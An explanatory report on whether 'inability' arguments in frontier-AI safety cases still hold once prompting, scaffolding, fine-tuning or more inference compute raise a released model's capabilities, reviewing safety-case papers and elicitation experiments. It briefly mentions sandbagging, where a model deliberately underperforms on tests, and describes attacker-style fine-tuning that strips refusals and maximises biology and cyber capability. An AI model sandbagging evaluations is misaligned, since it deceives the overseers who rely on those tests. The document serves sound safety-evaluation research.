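# Whether inability arguments in AI safety cases survive later capability enhancement

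## What an inability argument claims and what can change after release

An inability argument justifies releasing an AI system on the ground that the system is too weak to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have relied on this reasoning, often without stating it. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, find too little to worry about, and release it. But users, attackers and the developer can all make the same model more capable later, with better instructions, extra software, further training or more computing time. Whether the argument still holds then depends on its exact claim and on who can make which changes.

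### Where safety cases come from

In its full form, an inability argument is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear installations and required operators to produce a safety case, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recount in their review of six industries, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and British defence did so in the 1990s. Aviation has adopted them only in part. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* covers safety cases for aerodromes and air traffic services, and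 the armed forces require them for military aircraft, but regulators certify civil airliners without one.

With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met it. This suits technology that changes faster than rules do, because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which designs are safe, as it would to write detailed technical rules. However, Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, report no conclusive evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, partly because catastrophes are too rare to give useful statistics.

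In nuclear power, the company that holds the site licence writes the safety case and runs the plant within the limits set in the case, which government inspectors assess. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for those inspectors, licence conditions require the company to review its cases periodically and to justify the safety of modifications to an existing facility.

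*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division of labour for AI. The developer writes the case, an internal team or an outside party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to decide on release. Each case should also state its scope: which system it covers, who gets access and how, how long the case holds (the deployment window), and which later changes it allows for. One such change is fine-tuning after release, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. The developer has to say whether the case still holds after fine-tuning or a new one is needed.

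AI researchers may have adopted a narrow version of safety-case practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes them for using safety cases to justify a system once it exists, which safety engineers regard as only part of the job. A nuclear safety case, for example, starts at the design stage and continues until the plant is decommissioned.

### The robber and the diamond

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might put in a safety case into four kinds, and illustrated them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever it lies. A control argument accepts that the AI system might do harm if left free and relies on restrictions such as monitoring, just as jail restrains a robber. A trustworthiness argument accepts that the system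 could do harm but relies on its reliably good behaviour, like that of a robber who does not steal. A deference argument relies on the word of an AI adviser whose judgement people have reason to trust, as the diamond's owner might rely on the word of the head of a security service.

Because infants grow, the owner has good grounds for leaving the diamond on the table this afternoon but not for ten years. Unlike an infant, an AI model normally becomes more capable only through someone else's work, because its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed once training ends. Clymer and colleagues mention an exception, in which a system that keeps learning in use might talk with biology professors hundreds of times and work out steps towards a biological weapon that it had not known before.

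Under this definition, an inability argument must show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it for anyone to download and lifted every restriction. A developer who says a model is too weak, and adds that outsiders cannot retrain it because the company keeps the files private, is also relying on a control argument. Developers can combine the two arguments, but they then need separate evidence that the files are secure.

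Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move on to the other arguments as systems grew stronger. They reasoned that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

### From a harm to a test score

A basic inability argument has five steps: name the harm, list the ways to cause it, choose proxy tasks, elicit the model's capabilities, and compare the result with a threshold. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply these steps to cyberattacks. The harm is an unacceptable rise in cyber risk. Each way to cause it combines an attacker, a method and a target. Their main example is a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can list every combination,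 so they propose that the developer test at least the easiest ones. They reason that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they test it on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises. If the model fails them, that counts as evidence that it could not carry out the real attack. Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a prepared computer system. For other harms, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can correctly answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development, or whether it can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, as a sign that it could support itself on the internet.

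The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability. At their most thorough, they try many prompts, give the model tools, write software that lets it act as an agent, fine-tune it on relevant examples, and continue until further work yields little. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the inability argument stops applying. The cyber template uses human performance as the scale. Evaluators measure how well a non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice do on the same exercises with only internet search, and the argument holds if the model does not raise the non-expert's performance to the apprentice's level.

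Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, advise treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a success proves that the model can do a task, while repeated failures prove only that it failed in the ways the evaluators tried. An inability argument needs an upper bound that holds until the deployment window closes. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate premise that the system must remain unable to do the proxy tasks even as it learns or as people modify it. Test scores at release can't establish that premise, so the developer has to argue for it on other grounds.

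The problem also applies to developers who publish no safety case. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute co-wrote the cyber template. In its summary of the template, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the institute says that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

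### What people can change, and who can change it

A later enhancement is any change made after the safety case that makes the same model more capable. Davidson and colleagues surveyed a wider class they call post-training enhancements, which includes many changes that developers make before release. Their examples show that most of these changes are ordinary.

The simplest enhancement is prompting: a user asks the model to reason step by step, or shows it a few solved problems first. Someone can also extend what the model can do by connecting it to tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act as an agent. Without retraining the model, one group of chemists connected several instances of OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, code execution and a robot that handles liquids. Told only to synthesise ibuprofen,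 the agent looked up the chemistry, worked out a procedure and wrote the code for the robot.

A user can also ask a model for many attempts at a problem and choose among them, for example by taking the most common answer. Such methods often use more inference compute, which is the computation done while the model works on a task, though a user can also increase it by letting the model work for longer. LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions and pursues the promising ones, used about 80 times as much computation on programming problems as a single direct answer.

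Further training changes the model itself. In one case of fine-tuning, models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions to check them, and researchers trained the models on the correct ones. This took about 0.04% as much computation as the original training. Developers can also train a finished model much more than this. Google trained PaLM on a large collection of carefully cleaned scientific papers, using about a tenth as much computation as the original training. The resulting model, Minerva, was far better at mathematics.

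Minerva was an expensive exception, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The computation used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to build one, if they have access to it. Most users reach a model through the developer's servers and never hold its files. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on those servers, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer keeps the weights. With open weights, the developer releases the model files for anyone to download, run and modify.

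| Kind of later enhancement | Use through the developer's servers | Paid fine-tuning on those servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any user | Any customer | Anyone |
| Tools and scaffolding | Users who can write or copy the software | The same | Anyone with the software |
| Choosing among many attempts | Users, at a price per attempt | The same | Anyone with the hardware |
| More inference compute | Users, up to the developer's limits | The same | Anyone, up to the limits of their hardware |
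| Fine-tuning | Developer only | Customers, within the limits of the service | Anyone with data and modest hardware |
| Further training on a large scale | Developer only | Developer only | Any organisation with enough computing power |

Fine-tuning services differ in what they permit, so the middle column shows what such a service could make possible in principle. The developer can do everything in the table under any of the three arrangements, and has the strongest commercial reason to do so.

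Even under the most restrictive arrangement, ordinary users can make the changes in four of the six rows. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see what people do with it and stop them. It can do neither once the weights are open, and Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, because others copy it and pass it on. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses much the same control over whoever ends up with them, whatever form of access the safety case assumed.

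### Three ways the finding can be wrong

An inability finding can fail to hold after release because the tests missed an ability the model already had, someone later improved the same model, or a newer model replaced it.

Replacing the model is the easiest change to recognise. A safety case applies to one individual system, as Buhl and colleagues point out, so a sound finding about last year's model is no evidence that its successor is weak. The finding misleads only if the developer puts a new model into an existing product and keeps citing the old model's tests.

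Goemans and colleagues divide missed ability into weak elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below its ability. Safety assessors in older industries have also missed what was already there. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the inquiry he led into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard. Poor design and modifications going back to the 1960s had left fuel free to leak onto pipes at 400 degrees. The people who wrote the 2004–05 safety case could have found this danger, but they missed it and called the aircraft safe.

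The failure at issue here is later enhancement, in which the same model is improved after its tests. With AI models, this is hard to distinguish from ability that the tests missed. Suppose a model fails a test, and a year later somebody discovers that it can do the same task, with its weights unchanged, when asked to reason step by step. One can say that the model had the ability all along or that the new prompt supplied it, and no measurement will settle which.

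A workable rule is to count a method as a later enhancement if it was invented after the test, and as something the evaluators missed if it was already in circulation, since they could have known about it. The strictest elicitation standard in the cyber template fits this rule because it requires evaluators to keep going until no known approach seems likely to produce a large improvement.

Some cases are hard to classify as either weak elicitation or later enhancement. Goemans and colleagues observe that a state may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities and get more out of fine-tuning than evaluators who have never seen it. The data existed on the day of the test, but the evaluators had no access to it. Running a model ten thousand times on one problem is an old idea that may become affordable only when prices fall. The classification matters because the remedies differ. More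 careful testing fixes weak elicitation, but for a method that nobody has invented yet, the developer needs a forecast, or a way to test again and act on the result.

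## How the main safety-case papers allow for later gains in capability

Researchers worked out how to write inability arguments for frontier AI in three 2024 papers: Clymer and colleagues' in March, Buhl and colleagues' in October, and the cyber template from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute in November. Each group proposed a way to allow for a model improving after its tests.

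### The condition to meet

Clymer and colleagues split an inability argument into claims that the developer must defend separately, and later enhancement threatens two of them. The first is that the system will stay unable to do the proxy tasks until the deployment window closes. The second is that the red team, which plays the attacker for the developer, is about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm. Scaffolding makes the second claim hard to defend. Getting models to reason step by step greatly raised what they could do, and Clymer and colleagues expect more advances of this sort. They think a red team will probably miss the best scaffolding for any given task.

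Both claims depend on the same condition:

*M* + *G*(*a*, *T*) < *C*

*M* is the ability that evaluators measured, and *C* is the capability threshold. *G*(*a*, *T*) is the largest gain that anyone with access *a* can achieve by time *T*, the end of the deployment window. The margin of safety, *C* − *M*, has to be larger than *G*(*a*, *T*). The gain depends on access because someone who has the model files can do more to the model than someone who can only chat with it.

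Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test and the model scores 30. If the best methods within reach would add 20 points in six months and 40 in a year, the developer can defend a six-month window, when the score would reach 50, but not a one-year window, when it would reach 70.

The formula assumes that gains add up on a single scale, but new scaffolding may help a great deal with easy exercises and not at all with hard ones. *M* is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the margin has to cover capabilities the evaluators missed as well as gains from techniques invented later.

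Clymer and colleagues offer developers three remedies: show a large margin, forecast the gains, or keep monitoring the model and reassess it.

### Leaving a margin

Evaluators can't tell from a model's failure at a dangerous task how close it came to succeeding. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest also testing it on parts of the task and on easier versions. If the hardest task a model can do is the second in a series that ends with an autonomous cyberattack on real systems, the margin is the difference in difficulty between those two tasks. This shows where the model is in the series, but not how much better the scaffolding would have to get for the model to do the next task. To compare the margin with *G*, somebody has to measure both in the same units.

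Clymer and colleagues give tests for dangerous capabilities their top mark for maximum strength, meaning that such tests could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level with no other argument, on the condition that the developer shows a large margin. They require the margin because it is hard to rule out later modifications making AI systems dangerous, a warning they add even after calling GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also give the tests the top mark for practicality, meaning that a frontier company could put them in place within a year without fundamental research advances. In their discussion, however, they lower this mark to "moderate - strong" because researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out a model's full ability.

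The tests get the lowest mark for scalability. Each new generation of models raises *M* while the threshold stays roughly the same, so the margin shrinks. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect inability arguments to lose their central place in safety cases once models cross the thresholds. Later enhancement would remain a problem if, as the AI Security Institute expects, the arguments that come next still rely on some claims about inability. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse would still have to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, and better scaffolding could undermine that claim too.

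Buhl and colleagues made the margin an explicit assumption of the safety case. They sketched a case for an imaginary model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and that anyone with a free account could use through the developer's servers. The sketch includes a "buffer" of one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus further training with over 10% of the computation used in the original pre-training. The developer must prepare a new safety case once enhancements exceed the buffer.

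This has an advantage over a plain expiry date, because a year of unusually fast progress would end the safety case early. It also makes the developer commit to a figure that reviewers can dispute. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim that it would be sufficient. Experiments would have to show whether the buffer is large enough. Even in principle, though, the buffer allows for the *expected* gain from a year of scaffolding and prompting, while the condition concerns the largest gain within reach. The same sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Progress exceeds the forecast in many ordinary years, so a buffer set at the forecast contributes little towards such a strict target, and the rest of the safety case would have to supply nearly all of the assurance.

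Someone also has to notice when the buffer runs out. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can measure the computation used in fine-tuning and rerun its tests with new scaffolding. For other changes, such as wider access, Buhl and colleagues let the developer list which ones call for an update to the safety case.

### Forecasting the gain

A developer could instead try to estimate *G* directly. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the relationship between training compute and capabilities. This method is better suited to predicting the capabilities of the next model than later gains in the present one, since new scaffolding makes a model more capable without more training. To predict those gains, a forecaster would first have to work out how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as each enhancement.

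Buhl and colleagues include a forecast of this kind in the evidence for their imaginary model, which extrapolates trends in the effect of post-deployment enhancements. But they also list how to incorporate such enhancements as an open question for inability arguments.

Clymer returned to the subject in 2025 in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* In his account of elicitation, a developer cannot test what every future user will do, so it substitutes a red team that is at least as capable as those users. If the red team fails to get dangerous performance out of the model, the users should fail too. But training and scaffolding methods might improve radically, and Clymer thinks a developer probably cannot assemble a red team that can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

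He is more hopeful about weaker opponents. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and its members would probably be more skilled. When researchers publish a better way to fine-tune or scaffold models, both the terrorists and the red team can read about it. But the comparison holds up over time only if the red team keeps working after release, because a team that disbanded on release day would have tried only the methods known by then.

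In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method for quantifying confidence to a seven-component fragment of the cyber template. They found that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach for components that require judgement about uncertain future outcomes, and a forecast of what people will invent requires such judgement. If a developer is only 80% sure that nobody will find a large enough enhancement in time, they can be at most 80% confident in an argument that needs this premise, however careful their testing.

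The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer might do better with several different arguments for the same claim. For example, a safety case could support the forecast with a large margin, so that the forecast only has to be roughly right.

### Testing again, and who holds the weights

Monitoring replaces one long forecast with a series of short ones. In his analysis for Redwood Research, Clymer proposes treating a changing deployment as a sequence of periods during which conditions stay roughly fixed. The developer reruns its tests as scaffolding and training methods advance, and responds if the model has become dangerous. The condition then becomes:

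*M*<sub>latest</sub> + *G*(*a*, *d* + *r*) < *C*

Here *d* is the time until the next test, and *r* is the time the developer needs to get the results and then restrict or withdraw the model. In the earlier example, a second test after six months might show that the model now scores 50 with the newest methods. If it could gain another 20 points over the following six months, the developer can no longer wait six months to retest. It could test again in a few weeks or withdraw the model. Retesting has warned the developer before the argument failed, though it has not made the model weaker. A sudden advance could still use up the whole margin between two tests.

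Clymer and colleagues recommended that outside auditors do the monitoring and that a system's certification be revoked immediately if new evidence invalidates its safety case. They would also require regulators to reassess a system before its deployment window is extended, much as nuclear regulators do when a licence comes up for renewal.

All of this conflicts with the definition of an inability argument, which must hold even if the weights are published. Clymer and colleagues add that monitoring works only while the weights are secure, because otherwise the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that relies on retesting and withdrawal is therefore partly making a control argument, for which Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite.

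A developer might reply that the definition refers to "any realistic setting", and that it isn't realistic to expect a well-guarded model to become public. That's a fair reading for some models, but the safety of the release then depends on how well the model is guarded as well as on its limited capabilities.

No such combination is available for open-weight models. The developer cannot withdraw the model, so *r* has no limit, and the deployment window has no natural end because anyone can keep running a copy. Everyone who might want to improve the model has access to it. Retesting can still help to warn the public and inform decisions about the next release, but it cannot bring this release back within the condition. That leaves only the margin and a forecast that has to cover the longest period and the widest range of people. Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for an open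 model may need more foresight and a more future-proof approach to modelling risks, but they don't work out what that would involve.

### Where enhancement enters the cyber template

The cyber template fits these remedies into a detailed argument. Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the model must not raise a non-expert, such as a data analyst, to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack, while the apprentice has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience.

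The capture-the-flag exercises come in two sets, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. In the worked example, the model attempts the exercises as an agent while a human supervisor can add prompts or adjust the scaffolding. Goemans and colleagues include such tests because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

Goemans and colleagues address later enhancement near the bottom of their argument, where the developer has to show that its evaluators tried hard enough. They suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards for AI agents, including Cybench for security exercises and SWE-bench for software repair, and watch sites where programmers share their work. This would show evaluators how people are improving similar models already in use.

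Goemans and colleagues also record a defeater, or reason the claim might fail, which is that some people have incentives to keep their improvements secret. This affects the red-team comparison too, since the red team can match lone attackers only on methods that somebody has published. They propose setting the capability thresholds conservatively, so that a hidden improvement does not immediately make the model dangerous. They propose the same remedy for attackers with private training data, but give no figure for the size of this safety margin.

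The definitions in Goemans and colleagues' appendix leave unclear what period the claim covers. The strictest standard of elicitation requires the methods that people *currently* consider best. A broader definition counts elicitation as inadequate if it falls short of what the attacker could foreseeably do, which takes some account of the future but sets no date. Their step-by-step account of the template includes no claim that the model will stay below the threshold for the whole deployment window, although Clymer and colleagues had made this a separate claim eight months earlier. A developer could therefore complete the conventional branch carefully and still have little evidence that the model will stay below the threshold next year.

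The template's provisions for action after release all support its claim about novel attacks. Nobody can test in advance for attacks of an unknown kind, so Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to monitor for them. They also require a protocol for updating the safety case when circumstances change and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. But if new scaffolding let the data analyst carry out a familiar attack, the failure would be in the conventional branch, which has neither protocol attached. Developers should extend both protocols to cover this case, and could do so easily.

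Even then, the protocols might not work in time. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could occur faster than the people monitoring can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. They say a comprehensive safety case should include remedies for both problems, but they do not develop any. In the retesting condition, the commercial pressure not to shut down lengthens *r*.

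### Keeping the safety case up to date

A revision protocol is one part of a broader practice of updating the safety case itself. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track indicators after release that bear on the claims in the case, and decide in advance which conditions would require an update. Updates could come at regular intervals or in response to events such as significant post-deployment enhancements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds that a case may need updating even when the model has not improved, because the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, a would-be attacker needs less help from the model. The threshold *C* then falls, and a model can exceed it without any change in its abilities.

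Safety engineers from older industries think AI researchers still give too little weight to this practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to the idea of a deployment window because it separates the decision to release a system from the decisions that shaped it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only one step in the safety argument.

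They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument that connects the two. This matters for later enhancement because evidence that a developer has written an emergency protocol does not show that the developer would notice a problem soon enough or would be willing to shut down a profitable product. A reviewer would need an argument on both points.

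The broader criticism of neglect is only partly fair to the 2024 papers. Clymer and colleagues asked for continuous monitoring, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan themselves acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. The criticism applies better to the conventional branch of the cyber template.

Through-life practice could also help with the condition itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan give the example of changing a model's initial training to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This would lower *M* and might also lower *G*, because anyone fine-tuning the model later would have to supply the missing knowledge. They do not propose a way to estimate how much capability people could add after release, so a developer following their advice would need to get that estimate elsewhere.

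AI also differs from the older industries in a way that better procedures cannot remove. A nuclear operator modifies its plant on its own site and has to justify the change. People who build a better agent around an AI model need not tell the developer, and if they have their own copy of the weights, the developer may never find out.

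## Experiments on how much a finished model can be improved

The safety-case papers do not give developers a figure for *G*, which is how much people could improve a model after its tests. Researchers have been trying to measure such gains since 2023, first by comparing published results and later by improving finished models as far as they could in the time they had.

### Two early estimates

Researchers report enhancements on different tests, and it is hard to say whether ten points in mathematics is worth more than ten points in a knowledge quiz. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues got round this by converting each gain into training computation. Suppose that a model trained with *C* operations scores *p*, and an enhancement raises its score to *q*. If a model without the enhancement would have needed *C′* operations to reach *q*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. (Here *C*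 is an amount of training, not the capability threshold.)

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. The model then beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5.

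Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains are narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with calculation. They also could not tell how much several enhancements achieve together, which a developer would need to know to estimate *G*.

Some of these gains have probably disappeared since. In the survey, asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such instructions did not improve the scores of two open-weight models on security exercises. Developers now train many models to reason this way, so a test at release already includes the benefit.

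In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measured how much later work had improved a single underlying model, GPT-4. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple website. With only its initial training, the model completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30% in the same scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

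METR then tried to raise the score by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, plus or minus six points, so the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent.

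The true gains may have been larger, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service and left several obvious techniques untried. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% probably understates what that model could do, which would make the true gains smaller.

### What a margin of 20 points is worth

METR's scores show how much a safety margin depends on the work put into the test. Suppose a developer requires a margin of 20 percentage points on these tasks (an invented figure).

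If the developer tests the raw model, it scores 5%, and the developer can claim the model is safe because the score is below a threshold of 25%. OpenAI's ordinary post-training then raises the score to 30%, and the claim fails. If the developer instead tests the June 2023 version, it scores 30%, and the developer sets the threshold at 50%. METR's extra work raises the score to 38%, or 44% at the top of the margin of error, and the claim holds.

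Both claims had the same margin. A margin means little until evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities competently, because the gap between the score and the threshold otherwise mostly reflects work they haven't done. Few developers would test only a raw model, but the same problem arises whenever a test omits something users will routinely do. Some of the 25 points may have come after release, since GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023 and the 30% figure is for the update three months later.

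### Fine-tuning by an attacker

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had only Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and no help from experts or stronger models. The test was 36 capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. The agent initially solved 58% of them at the first attempt, and the most effective method raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

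With that method, the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again, without any fine-tuning. Part of the gain therefore comes from comparing many attempts with one. An attacker can make as many attempts as they like when studying a program on their own computer, but not when facing a login page that locks the account after several failures.

Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, taken from a separate set of exercises, and it then did better on the test set as well. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less. The seven earlier evaluations they compared, including OpenAI's tests of its o3 model, had at most given models more attempts or more steps. None had let a model rewrite its instructions or learn from its successes.

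OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. The attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) has technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. It compared these versions with o3, which it had judged to be below "High", its threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

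The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. The cyber version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Other methods, including extra attempts and different training, added no more than four points.

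Wallace and colleagues found that the cyber version failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. They were not surprised that training on security exercises added little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent. This fits METR's finding from the year before, although here the experimenters had full access to the model and far more resources.

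These results contributed to the decision to release the model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High. For an open-weight release, these tests are much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because OpenAI measured some of the gain instead of assuming it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such tests as necessary before release.

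Outsiders still can't tell how far the fine-tuned model or o3 was from OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One that METR considered urgent was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. The fine-tuned model was roughly level with o3 in biology, and METR pointed out that o3 was itself close to High, having beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

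The review was narrow in other ways. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and the review did not cover attackers with greater resources. METR's example was a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues mention that their scaffolds were simple and that their training data was limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

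They also produced some evidence on whether developers can reduce *G* by leaving dangerous material out of the initial training. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 2025, in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous capabilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. Filtering may therefore help, but a developer would have to test whether its own filter was thorough enough.

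### More computation for each task

Users can also let a model work for longer. Evaluators limit how long it works with a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The success rate on AISI's tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises, only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

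An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so the amateur attacker in the cyber template, who has $1,000 to spend, could afford about a hundred runs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-point gain would exceed a 20-point margin even if the developer had fine-tuned the model perfectly before testing it. Competent elicitation therefore requires spending at least as much on each task as a determined user would.

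AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, succeeding four times out of five. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same success rate. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. A margin wide enough for one model may therefore be too narrow for its successor, even if evaluators repeat the same tests.

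The gains vary greatly between subject areas. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models more inference compute on five tests outside cybersecurity and let them submit several answers.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
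| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the usual limits were already generous, since AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a small budget and stayed level.

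Feedback explains some of the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct, and a user might not know which answer that was. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers seldom have this problem, because they can tell whether a break-in worked. In AISI's capture-the-flag data, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

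Two other results from 2026 show much smaller effects. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues doubled the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million. This barely helped, even though one model had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of exercises. The model had been spending its tokens unproductively, and returns were already diminishing before 1 million tokens. A single doubling is a modest test, but the small gain suggests that this model would have benefited little from AISI's larger budgets without a better way of working.

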